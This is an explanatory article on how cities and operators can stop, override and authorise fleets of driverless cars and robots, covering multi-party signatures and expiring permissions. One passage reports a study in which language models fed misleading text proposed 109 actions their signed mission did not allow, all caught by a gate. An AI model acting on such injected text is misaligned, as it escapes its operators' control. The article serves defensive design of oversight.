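In April, without waiting for a public explanation of the outage, China stopped issuing new licenses for cars that drive themselves without a human ready to intervene, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped altogether, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. Regulators also told local governments to review the safety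 of their own programmes.

The review ended in late June, and some cities then began to issue permits again. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that by October, Xpeng had permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. Wuhan has been slower. Residents managed to hail Apollo Go cars in some outlying districts in August, but in November local authorities were still describing road tests to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. Meanwhile, Baidu had updated the terms that passengers accept, which now list network faults, power failures and hacking among the known risks of a ride.

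### A stop needs a destination

The two fleets probably stopped for different reasons, but in both the cars treated standing still as the cautious choice. That is often right when a single car can't determine what to do, but not when it is in the middle lane of an elevated road or in front of an ambulance.

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Waymo and Apollo Go cars operate at the standard's Level 4, so they must be able to reach this condition without a human driver. The standard does not specify where the car must stop. Depending on what has failed, it may stop in its current lane, drive out of traffic or return to a depot.

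This flexibility makes sense because the least risky stop depends on what the car can still do. A car whose sensors have failed may have no better option than to brake in its lane, but one that has only lost its connection can still see and steer, so it can usually look for somewhere to pull over. In Zhu's view, the cars in Wuhan should ideally have reached the roadside. If the unofficial explanation is right, their safety routine stopped them in a way suited to a much worse fault.

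The definition also covers only one car at a time, so stops that minimize each car's own risk can together create a large risk for the city. Other drivers can go around one stopped taxi, but a hundred can jam a ring road, and people nowhere near the cars may wait longer for an ambulance. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that the designers of Baidu's "safe stop" had not considered how a large-scale failure would affect traffic.

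A command to stop a fleet should therefore specify the state the machines should end up in. A robotaxi might be told to clear the intersection, pull over at the first suitable place and let its passengers out. The command also needs a fallback for a car that cannot do this, such as braking in its lane, turning on its hazard lights and calling for help. The car has to store these instructions in advance, because it may need them when no command can reach it. The delivery robot that loses its connection halfway across a street needs stored instructions for the same reason.

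Waymo's retreat on 20 December shows that a fleet can take time to withdraw after the order is given. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. Suspending the service kept new passengers out of the cars but did not clear the streets, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. The depots were not a fully reliable place to send the cars either, because the power cut had reached some of Waymo's facilities hours earlier.

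In June 2026, Chinese regulators completed the final draft of a compulsory national standard that would require such a fallback (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). Companies may offer their cars remote assistance, but the driving system must not depend on it. If the connection becomes unstable or the assistance fails, the car has to handle the situation itself, for example by making a safe stop in a minimal risk condition. Manufacturers must also document how their systems deal with faults and show that these measures work. How much the standard would have changed in Wuhan depends on how strictly regulators interpret "safe", because a stop in the middle lane might already have qualified under a loose interpretation.

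### Who should decide at a dark signal

There is a good argument for remote confirmation: a car that wrongly enters an intersection can kill someone, while one that wrongly waits usually delays people by a few minutes. When only a few cars need confirmation at once, providing it takes little effort. A person may also recognize something that the software misreads, such as a police officer's improvised signals.

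People make mistakes too, and the car may act on them. Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned about remote assistance said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. According to the office's report, a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this.

Central control also gives a city a single company to call. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road immediately. "They complied," Lurie said, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If 829 cars had belonged to 829 owners, one phone call could not have done this. The state regulator could also demand an account of the whole fleet from one company.

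But a company can answer for its fleet without approving individual manoeuvres. Waymo would be just as responsible for a car that decided by itself to cross. The phone call is also weaker evidence for central control than it looks, because Lurie made it when dispatchers could not get through on the hotline, and a city can't rely on its mayor being able to reach the company. According to SFMTA, during an emergency in June 2025 Waymo had likewise dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

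Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppage was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. On this view, the cars worked as designed, but the company kept more of them on the road than its staff could support. As a remedy, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Both also wanted companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for exercises to test them.

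Reserves would shorten a backlog like the one in San Francisco, but they would not help a car that cannot reach them, which may have been the problem in Wuhan. An earthquake could cause both problems at once. Emergency crews can move some cars themselves, a form of local override for which California has its own rules, but this takes them away from other work. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, complained that crews were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

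A car that decides on board does not need an available employee or a working connection. But every car in the fleet runs the same software, so if that software misjudges a certain kind of intersection, all the cars will misjudge it, and no employee will be in a position to notice before the first crash. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but they do not show how large this risk is, because the company has not said how many of them its staff confirmed.

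Waymo's new arrangement is a compromise between the two. A person tells the cars once that a region has no power, and each car then makes more of its own decisions there. One message replaces many separate requests, so the human workload no longer grows with the number of cars and intersections. A car that doesn't receive the message still has to handle the outage without it.

On this evidence, cars should be able to get out of traffic without remote help, and remote staff should advise on decisions that can wait. A car that can't determine how to handle a dark traffic signal could often turn off the road or pull over before requesting help. If the reply took 15 minutes, the passenger would be annoyed, but an ambulance could still get past.

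## California's rules for local override of driverless cars

When Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets in December 2025, California already had a law meant for such emergencies, but it was not due to take effect until 1 July 2026. The legislature had passed the law, section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, in 2024 as part of Assembly Bill 1777. It gives police, firefighters and dispatchers several ways to stop or move a driverless car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to test and deploy these cars, wrote the detailed regulations.

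Most of the duties fall on the "manufacturer", which includes companies that install self-driving technology in vehicles built by others. The duties apply only to vehicles with no human operator on board.

### Who may do what

California's rules, as published by FindLaw, require every manufacturer to run a free emergency phone line whenever its cars are on public roads. A remote operator with an overview of all the cars must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device, so that an official standing next to it, such as a firefighter, can reach a remote operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

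Some cars have an override system that lets a person on the spot move them. In an emergency, the manufacturer must give police and firefighters access to this system so that they can immobilize the car or move it out of the way. The manufacturer must also train them to use it.

An emergency geofencing message tells a manufacturer that its cars must leave or avoid an area. The sender can identify the area by street address, intersection or coordinates, and can use any commonly available means of communication. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the cars have no deadline for being gone.

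| Means | Who may use it | Who carries out the order | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Emergency response officials | Remote operator | Answer within 30 seconds |
| Voice device on the car | Officials near the car | Remote operator | Answer within 30 seconds |
| Geofencing message | Emergency response officials | Manufacturer, then its cars | Direction to the fleet within two minutes |
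| Override system, if the car has one | Police and firefighters | The person at the car | None |

"Emergency response officials" include dispatchers, police and other first responders, and the list is open-ended. So a paramedic can have a whole neighbourhood cleared of driverless cars, but isn't guaranteed access to the override in a car blocking the ambulance. Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the voice-device and override requirements, but not from those for the phone line or geofencing messages.

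The DMV adopted its regulations on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, the same day as section 38751, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies certify that they comply when they apply for a permit or ask to change its terms. A testing permit lasts two years, so its holder must certify again at renewal. A commercial permit has no expiry date under the DMV's deployment rules, so a robotaxi company that already had one might not have to certify compliance for a long time, although it has had to comply with section 38751 since July.

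### From a fire commander to the wheels

Before a fire commander can use a geofencing message to keep driverless cars away from a burning warehouse, the fire department must notify each manufacturer that it wishes to send such messages. The manufacturer then has 30 business days to supply the information the department needs to send them. Section 38751 does not specify how a manufacturer should check that a message is genuine. The manufacturer probably chooses the method when it sets up the phone number, email address or web form for receiving messages.

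During an emergency, the commander may send the message personally but is more likely to radio a dispatcher, who adds the location and an estimate of how long the emergency will last. If several companies have cars in the city, each needs its own message, because the law does not create a shared channel.

At each company, staff or software must decide whether the message is real and turn the location into an area on a map. A street address marks only a point, so two companies could draw different boundaries around the same fire. Each company's servers then send the instruction to its cars over a mobile network, and each car plans a route out of the area or around it.

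The message can be delayed at every step. The dispatcher may be handling other calls, the company may want to verify the sender, and the network may be down. The DMV requires companies to monitor their cars over a redundant communications network and to describe their protections if the link fails, but a car that is out of contact still won't learn about the fire. Even when everyone is on time, a car travelling at 20 miles per hour covers two thirds of a mile in two minutes, so one that starts half a mile away could reach the warehouse before its manufacturer has to send anything.

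Both the geofencing message and the override are forms of local override, because neither needs the operator's consent. But the geofencing message is local only in law, because an official responsible for the area issues the order but only the manufacturer can turn it into a command that the cars accept. Ukraine's list of permitted Starlink terminals similarly depends on SpaceX. California has taken away the manufacturer's right to refuse, but the manufacturer could still ignore the message, or fail to act on it through incompetence or overload.

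The override acts at the car itself, so a firefighter who can get in and drive the car away does not need the company's servers to be working. This is local control in the technical sense only if the override works without outside help, which the rules do not guarantee. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to publish instructions that let first responders remove a car "independently or in concert with" remote staff. SFMTA (2025), in a letter on the draft regulations, mentioned crews who relocate cars themselves "with help from remote assistants". If a remote employee has to unlock the controls first, a network outage that blocks the geofencing message will also disable the override.

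### What the department changed, and why

The DMV's first draft, published in April 2025, was stricter. A later version marked up by the DMV shows that the draft prohibited driverless cars from operating in an avoidance area until the agency that had sent the message allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond section 38751. The DMV agreed in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, and the adopted rule only requires the manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for a stated time.

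This change affects who is at fault when a car stays in the area. Under the draft, a car would have been in breach simply by operating there. Under the adopted wording, a manufacturer that sends the direction within two minutes has arguably met its obligation, even if some cars never receive it. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* describes a stricter rule, reporting that cars already inside the area must leave and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

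The draft would also have required an override system. Manufacturers of cars designed from scratch to be driverless replied that their vehicles have no manual controls for a firefighter to use. Others argued that only the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, may dictate a vehicle's equipment. The department again gave way and limited the requirement to cars that already have such a system. A company can therefore avoid the requirement by building a car without one, in which case officials depend on the voice device and the phone line. Federal vehicle regulation could also preempt the voice device requirement, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal commentary site.

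Some commenters also feared that published instructions for overriding a car would invite misuse. The department kept the instructions for cars that have an override, which was probably the right decision. Thousands of firefighters and police officers need to know the procedure, so it would not have stayed secret for long, and an override should be safe even when people know how it works.

San Francisco had the opposite complaint, that the rules relied too much on companies' own assurances. In a letter sent two days before the power cut that overloaded Waymo's hotline, SFMTA asked for monthly figures on how many emergency calls each company answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. It suggested that the DMV could require companies with poor records to improve before they added cars or expanded into new areas. The adopted testing rules require monthly reports on immobilized cars,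 hard braking and miles driven, but not on how quickly companies answer emergency calls.

### Forged messages, needless orders and stolen keys

In k-of-n terms, a geofencing message needs approval from only one member of a group of many thousands. This makes it fast but also fairly easy to capture. The main protection is that the message can only keep cars out of a place. It can't start them, send them to a chosen destination or change their software.

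A forged message could still disrupt a lot of traffic, because section 38751 sets no maximum size or duration for an avoidance area. Somebody who impersonated a dispatcher could declare all of downtown off limits at rush hour and push hundreds of cars onto the surrounding streets. The DMV requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". But in this attack, the manufacturer would be tricked into sending the cars a genuine command.

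Public warning systems face a similar problem. In September 2026, DAS, a vendor of alerting equipment, filed comments on federal proposals for the US Emergency Alert System, including a requirement for valid digital signatures on some messages (DAS, 2026). DAS also discussed a universal identifier that would follow one alert across several distribution paths. In geofencing, signatures would let a manufacturer quickly check which agency had sent a message, and a shared identifier would help a dispatcher extend or cancel the same order at every company. But each agency would need to manage keys, whereas now any official with an ordinary phone may be able to send a message.

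Until then, a manufacturer could obey a plausible message at once, then call the agency back on a known number and cancel the order if it proves false. A needless detour of a few minutes usually does much less harm than a robotaxi driving over a fire hose. But an order to clear half a city should be checked first, though the two-minute deadline leaves little time to do so.

A real official might also clear an area without good cause, for example to keep the cars' cameras away from a protest. The law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The official's estimate of the duration must be reasonable. But no supervisor has to approve the message, and section 38751 gives the manufacturer no way to contest it.

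The DMV's regulations provide hearings for companies that lose a permit or have it restricted. If the department suspends a commercial permit immediately, the company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime. This procedure applies only to the department's decisions about permits, so it doesn't cover a police officer's decision about a street. It would also be too slow for an order that may last an hour.

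The better safeguard is a review afterwards, which requires records. Neither section 38751 nor the adopted testing rules require anyone to log who sent a message, when it arrived or when the manufacturer directed its fleet. Without those records, it would be hard to prove that a company had missed the deadline or that an official had repeatedly issued needless orders. The DMV can demand information about emergency incidents, but it first has to know that there is something to ask about.

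The rule on duration is stronger. Every message must include an initial time limit, and the prohibition lapses unless an official extends it. Under the April 2025 draft, an agency that forgot to lift an order would have kept cars out indefinitely. Now the cars could return during a fire that lasts longer than expected if nobody remembers to extend the order. That risk seems preferable, since people at the fire will notice the cars, whereas a prohibition left in place by mistake may go unnoticed. However, the law doesn't limit how often an official may extend an order.

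The damage from a stolen override credential would depend on the manufacturer's design, since the rules do not specify whether police and firefighters should use a key, a code or a call to remote staff. With any design, a thief has to be at the car and can take only one car at a time. The worst design would be a single code that opens every car in the fleet, because the company would have to replace a stolen code at every police and fire station. Having remote staff unlock each car would make theft harder, but the override would again depend on a working connection.

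### Cars that cannot obey

In July 2026, the month the emergency rules took effect, driverless cars ran out of battery in gridlock in San Francisco. The new powers would not have moved them, because a car with an empty battery cannot follow a direction to leave, however quickly the manufacturer sends it, and a firefighter cannot drive it away. Such a car needs a tow truck, which may be stuck in the same traffic.

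Cars can also get stuck when they have plenty of charge. SFMTA described an incident in which driverless cars came too close to an emergency scene and then reported that they could not move because the crews or their equipment were too near. A geofencing message works much better on cars that have not yet arrived than on those already in the way.

The rules are weak on the physical removal of cars. SFMTA reported waits of up to 90 minutes for a company's field staff, sometimes while several cars were obstructing emergency operations. It asked the DMV for a time limit so that companies could not use police and firefighters as "valets for disabled AVs at taxpayer expense". The DMV set no limit. It also dropped a proposal that companies describe the number, location and response times of their retrieval staff, after commenters argued that these details change too often.

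However, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect, companies with driverless testing permits must report each month on cars that stopped in an active travel lane and needed a human driver or retrieval. The reports cover how long each car was stopped, who moved it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. This should make it easier to spot when several cars in a fleet fail together. SFMTA warned that companies might leave out cars that are waiting for remote help, since it is arguable whether these are "unable" to continue. If so, the reports could miss backlogs like the one in December 2025.

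### Why a robotaxi has no emergency-stop button

Factories solved a simpler version of this problem long ago. An industrial machine usually has a large red emergency-stop button within reach of the people around it. Anyone may press it, without a key or anyone else's agreement. The button stays down until someone releases it, and even then the machine does not restart until its operators give a separate command.

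Only police and firefighters are entitled to use California's override, but they can move the car as well as immobilize it. A thief who obtained their access could therefore do more than a vandal with a stop button.

There are good reasons not to copy the factory stop button directly. Stopping a machine on a factory floor is normally safe, and most of the people near it work there. Stopping a car in a traffic lane is often unsafe, and anyone on the street could press the button as a joke.

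Yet firefighters sometimes need to be certain that a machine will stay still, and the button provides that certainty. SFMTA's letter describes a crew that arrived at an overturned vehicle with injured people inside and found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped nearby. The crew could not quickly confirm from outside that the cars would stay stopped, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients. An earlier draft of the regulations would have required an exterior indicator showing whether a car would stay stopped. The DMV removed that requirement on the grounds that vehicle equipment is a federal matter.

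A button that worked only on a stopped car would meet this need without letting anyone halt moving traffic. A prankster could still hold a robotaxi at a red light, so the company would want its remote staff to be able to release the car. But then firefighters would again be relying on someone they couldn't see. Giving the key only to emergency crews would solve that problem, but a bystander who reached the crash first couldn't use the button.

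## Requiring several parties to approve a start or a stop

In California, a single official can order driverless cars out of an area. An order that sends 1,000 delivery robots onto the streets could do much more harm if the wrong person gave it, so the owners may prefer k-of-n approval. For example, the operator, the manufacturer, the city, an insurer and a delivery platform might each hold one key, and the robots would start only if three of the five agreed.

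### Three signatures or one

The simplest version uses separate signatures. Every robot stores the five public keys, the holders sign the same order with their own private keys, and a robot obeys once it has valid signatures from three different holders. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a signature took about 0.09 milliseconds on a test computer, and assumes 0.32 milliseconds for a small robot. At the assumed speed, a robot could check three signatures in about a millisecond.

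With a threshold signature, the robot checks one signature against one public key. Each holder has a share of the matching private key, and nobody has the whole key. Any three shares are enough to sign.

If any two of three holders are enough, the secret can be the starting height of a straight line. Suppose the line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. It reaches heights 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps, and each holder gets one of these points. Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7, but a single point fits lines with every possible starting height. If three holders have to agree, a parabola replaces the line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Real systems use very large whole numbers and a form of clock arithmetic. Each holder's device uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature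 without the devices ever reassembling the secret.

Both versions protect against the theft of a single key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes cryptocurrency custodians moving to such schemes for this reason. For a fleet, the two differ mostly in administration. If a key holder leaves, a company that uses separate signatures must update the list of public keys on every robot. With a threshold signature, it can issue new shares without changing anything on the robots. But a threshold signature normally doesn't show which three people signed, which an investigator would want to know. The holders' devices also have to exchange messages to produce it, and the initial setup must not let anyone see the whole key. With only five holders, separate signatures are probably the better choice.

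### What an approval has to name

An order that says only "start the robots" is too vague, even with five valid signatures. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a more careful arrangement, in which a software gate sits between the AI model that plans a robot's work and the controller that moves the robot. An operator signs a mission, and the gate compares every action the model proposes with that mission. A separate check determines whether the action is physically safe, and the robot acts only if both checks succeed.

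The mission has to be specific, since each missing detail would give someone a way to misuse it:

| What the approval names | What someone could do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| The robot | Use the approval on a different, stronger robot |
| The mission and its version | Carry out a plan that the operator has since replaced |
| The action, objects, places and limits | Enter other rooms, carry other goods or drive faster |
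| The expiry time | Keep the approval and use it months later |
| A one-time number | Use the approval repeatedly before it expires |

Riskier actions require more approvals. Driving along a public corridor might require approval from one operator, while entering a restricted area might require an operator and a supervisor. Disabling a safety interlock might require approval from any k of the n members of a larger group. The gate translates each action into a standard form before it looks up the risk, so the AI model can't lower the requirement by describing the action differently.

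Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, using misleading text meant to change the mission. In 240 trials, the models proposed 109 actions that the mission did not allow, and the gate rejected all of them. In a separate test, it rejected 11 unauthorized actions and accepted all seven legitimate ones. Only one of the 11 was an attempt to bypass the requirement for several approvals, so the results are better evidence for specific missions than for k-of-n approval. The tests used neither a physical robot nor a full simulator.

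During development, the gate once allowed a robot to return to base when it should have refused, because the signed mission left out the condition that the battery had to be low. The gate enforced the mission as written, so extra signatures would have helped only if one of the signers had noticed the omission.

The main burden of approval is probably the time it takes people. A gate that needs three separate signatures does three times as much checking as a gate that needs one, but Chepuri and Srivastava expect the wait for supervisors to take much longer than the computation. They recommend measuring the two separately, for instance with a small user study. Supervisors can save time by approving a class of low-risk actions in advance, but an attacker can do more with a broader approval.

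An expiry time limits how long an approval can be used, but a one-time number is needed to stop someone from reusing it within that period. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested both protections in software that lets people restart an AI agent after it has halted. The software accepted approvals with a time stamp within 300 seconds of its own clock. It accepted all 1,000 approvals that were off by 299 seconds and rejected all 1,000 that were off by 301. A rightful approval would fail if the signer's clock were six minutes wrong. When Fernandez submitted one approval 1,000 times within the permitted window, the software accepted it every time. Once the software kept a record of the numbers it had already seen, it accepted the approval only once. On a robot, this record has to survive a restart, or a used approval could work again.

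### Five keys and the two dangers

The right value of k depends on how often keys are compromised and how often their holders are unavailable. Suppose each of five keys has a 5 percent chance of being compromised during some period, through theft or bribery, and each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when an order needs approval. Assume for now that these events are independent.

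A wrongful approval becomes possible when an attacker has at least k keys:

P(wrongful approval) = Σ C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5−j), for j from k to 5.

Here C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys out of five. For k = 3, there are ten ways to choose three keys, so the chance of exactly three compromised keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.00113. Adding the chance of four or five gives about 0.0012.

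The group is paralysed when fewer than k holders are available, which means that at least 6 − k of them are not:

P(paralysis) = Σ C(5, j) × 0.10^j × 0.90^(5−j), for j from 6 − k to 5.

For k = 3 this is 0.0081 for exactly three unavailable holders and 0.0005 for four or five, or about 0.0086 in total.

| Approvals needed | Wrongful approval | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.23 | 0.00001 |
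| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.41 |

A single key held by one party would have a 0.05 chance of wrongful approval and a 0.10 chance of paralysis. The 3-of-5 rule makes both much less likely, so adding holders and raising k together can reduce both dangers. A 1-of-5 rule makes wrongful approval more than four times as likely as with a single key, because a thief needs only one of the five keys.

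The paralysis figures assume that a holder whose key is compromised still signs rightful orders. This is plausible if a thief has copied the key, but a bribed holder could also refuse to sign them. If every compromised holder refuses, the chance of paralysis under 3-of-5 rises from 0.0086 to 0.024.

If every key is required, losing one can lock out even experts. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic association for cryptographers, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* says that all three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, and the association had to void the election. NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own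 Election Results* reports that future elections will require only two of the three parts. An unavailable keyholder may return, but a lost key is gone for good, so a fleet also needs a way to replace keys before too many are lost.

### Why a stop should need fewer approvals

Starting and stopping a fleet call for different values of k because the more harmful error is a wrongful start in the first case and paralysis in the second. A wrongful start lets an attacker put 1,000 machines on the streets, whereas paralysis keeps them in the depot and leaves some lunch orders undelivered. A wrongful stop interrupts deliveries and may block sidewalks, but paralysis leaves a dangerous fleet running.

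The figures for five holders make it possible to estimate how low k should be for a stop. Let W be the cost of a wrongful stop, F the cost of failing to stop the fleet in an emergency, and r the chance that an emergency occurs during the period. Assume that an attacker who has enough keys will use them. Each rule then has an expected cost of

P(wrongful approval) × W + r × P(paralysis) × F.

Going from three approvals to two raises the chance of a wrongful stop by 0.0214 and lowers the chance of paralysis by 0.0081, which is worthwhile if rF is more than about 2.6 times W. Going from two approvals to one raises the chance of a wrongful stop by another 0.204 but lowers the chance of paralysis by only 0.00045, so it is worthwhile only if rF is more than about 450 times W. If the chance of an emergency is one in ten, 2-of-5 is the best rule whenever a failed stop is between 26 and 4,500 times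 as bad as a wrongful one. This range is wide, so the owners don't need precise estimates.

Letting any one holder stop the fleet therefore carries a high risk of unwanted stops. An attacker could stop it in almost a quarter of all periods, and holders could also stop it by mistake. If each holder had a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 10 percent. A reasonable compromise is to let one holder stop the robots on a few streets and require two to stop robots across the whole city.

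A wrongful stop can also injure people. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping robots within safety limits as conditions change, gives the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Withdrawing the robot's authorization halfway through could cause the harm that the safety rules are meant to prevent. The proposal therefore separates withdrawing authorization from physically stopping the robot. A robot that has lost its full authorization can continue under tight limits, while a breach of a hard safety limit may still require an immediate stop. Requiring only a few approvals makes much more sense for an order to finish safely and then stop than for an order to cut the power.

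Restarting robots after a stop should be as hard as starting them. *NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a design for navigation software in which a robot can lose its permission to move because of an obstacle or a timeout, without waiting for the software that plans its route. Before the robot can move again, the stop must be cleared, and the robot needs up-to-date information about its surroundings and a new permission. Each permission has a version number, so commands that were waiting when the robot stopped cannot take effect later. A fleet could use the same method by requiring every start approval to name the most recent stop, so that nobody could restart the robots with an approval signed before that stop.

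Qin and colleagues apply a similar asymmetry to robots that change roles, for example when a delivery robot with a low battery switches to patrol. A robot may take a role with strictly fewer permissions once a quorum of the fleet (67 robots in a fleet of 100) has acknowledged the change. A role with more permissions needs a countersignature from the human operator. The operator can also reserve some roles, such as delivering medication in a hospital, for case-by-case decisions.

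The tests used real signatures and a simulated network. Switching to a role with fewer permissions took a median of 6.0 milliseconds in a fleet of ten and 17.7 milliseconds in a fleet of 100, compared with 2.1 and 4.8 milliseconds without approval. For roles with more permissions, the operator could approve a limited allowance in advance. About 71 percent of the requests then needed no live response, and doubling the allowance raised this to 87 percent. If the operator is unreachable, a robot can use the remaining allowance or move to a safer role, but other requests must wait or lapse.

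A genuine countersignature from the operator was not enough to prevent misuse. The full system also checks the evidence for each request and limits how far a robot's permissions can rise above a starting level set by the operator, so that small approvals cannot add up to a large one. It blocked all 7,500 attempts at each of four kinds of misuse. A simpler version that required the operator's signature but lacked the evidence check and the limit stopped only one of the four kinds.

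The scheme has two weaknesses as a model for a real fleet. The operator has a single key, and anyone who stole it could approve any role. Requiring several countersignatures would reduce this risk but take longer. The simulation also assumed that the operator typically responds in 85 milliseconds, which a computer could do but which is too short for a person to read the request.

### Weaknesses that all the signers share

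The arithmetic so far treats the five keys as independent. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a shared weakness that defeats all five signers at once. The chance of wrongful approval under 3-of-5 is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011,

almost ten times as high as before. Requiring all five signatures would lower it only to about 0.010, because the shared weakness accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, and the chance of paralysis would still be 0.41. At this point, finding the shared weakness is worth far more than adding signers.

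The theft of about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how a requirement for several approvals can fail. Bybit's wallet required at least three signers, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers' screens showed a legitimate-looking transaction while they were approving a different one, as Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains. Requiring ten signers would have added little protection if they had all relied on the same display.

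Fleet owners can reduce this risk by having signers read the order in separately developed software, on devices that show exactly what they are about to sign. The signers should also not all answer to the same authority. A chief executive can tell five employees of one company to sign, and a government may be able to force five companies in its country to do the same.

Holders can also become unavailable together. A 1 percent chance that a power cut or network failure puts all five out of reach would raise the chance of paralysis under 3-of-5 from 0.0086 to about 0.018. Under 1-of-5 it would rise from 0.00001 to 0.01, a thousandfold increase. To keep it nearly certain that somebody can stop the fleet, the holders therefore need to be in different places and use different networks.

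### What signature tests leave out

Fernandez also tested k-of-n approval with three simulated key holders, in seven scenarios of 1,000 events each. The software accepted every approval in the three scenarios with enough genuine signatures. It rejected every approval in the other four, which had too few signatures, a forged signature, or one key holder's signature twice. In 2,000 of these rejected events, an attacker with only one key was trying to meet a threshold of two.

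These are useful checks on the software, and an error in counting duplicate signatures would be a serious flaw. But if the software has no bugs and nobody can forge a signature, the results follow from the design. A program generated all the signatures, so the tests don't measure whether people read what they sign, answer the phone at night, or resist threats. Fernandez excludes compromised key holders and notes that a legitimate holder can sign a malicious decision, which the software will accept. The scheme does prevent the holder from credibly denying the signature.

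The 5 percent and 10 percent in the arithmetic are therefore assumptions that signature tests cannot confirm. A fleet's owners could learn more from drills, such as calling the key holders at random times to see how many respond, and occasionally sending an order with an obvious error to see how many sign it.

Adding signers could make each of them less careful, because each may assume that the others have checked the order. Suppose a lone signer would catch half of all bad orders. If three people all have to sign, and each catches only a fifth of the bad orders because they rely on one another, all three will miss 0.8³ = 51 percent. The company would then have slightly worse protection than with one signer, and would have to wait for two more people. Such carelessness is most likely with routine orders, such as the start of an ordinary working day, which signers may approve hundreds of times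 before they see a bad one.

### Permissions that expire

A lease, meaning a permission that expires, can stop a robot that no signed order can reach. Suppose every robot has a ten-minute lease, which the key holders' computers renew once a minute. To stop the fleet, the holders refuse to renew the leases. A robot in an underground garage will stop within ten minutes even though no message has reached it. At a walking pace of 5 kilometres per hour, it could travel about 800 metres before it stops.

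The drawback is that the robot cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken connection. When an outage begins, each robot has between nine and ten minutes left on its lease, so an eight-minute outage stops none of them and an eleven-minute outage stops them all. Starlink's software fault in July 2025 cut off Ukrainian troops for about two and a half hours. Drones on that network would have needed leases longer than that to keep flying, and a withdrawn permission would have taken equally long to take effect.

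Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, has a strict version of this mechanism. The company's *Robot Services* explains that users must register at least one "endpoint", a program that checks in with the robot periodically. If any endpoint misses its deadline or refuses permission, Spot turns off its motors. At each check-in the robot sends a new number, and the endpoint must return it with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the countdown, according to *E-Stop Service*. The exchange shows that the connection is live, but anyone could work out the answer, so Spot needs a separate login to identify who is connected. *Keepalive Service* describes a more general mechanism, in which users set policies for what the robot does after a timeout.

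If Spot has five endpoints, all five must keep allowing it to run, so any one of them can stop it. More generally, if renewing a lease needs k of n approvals, any n − k + 1 holders can stop the fleet by refusing. That means three holders under 3-of-5 renewal and two under 4-of-5 renewal. The 4-of-5 rule therefore matches the 2-of-5 rule for stopping, but the fleet would also stop if two holders' phones ran out of battery.

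Even a small risk of paralysis adds up when leases are renewed often. If people had to approve each renewal of a ten-minute lease, they would do so 144 times a day. Under 3-of-5, with a 0.0086 chance of paralysis each time and independent failures, the chance of at least one accidental stop in a day would be 1 − (1 − 0.0086)^144, or about 71 percent. People should therefore approve the start of each working day, and their computers should renew the leases automatically until someone objects.

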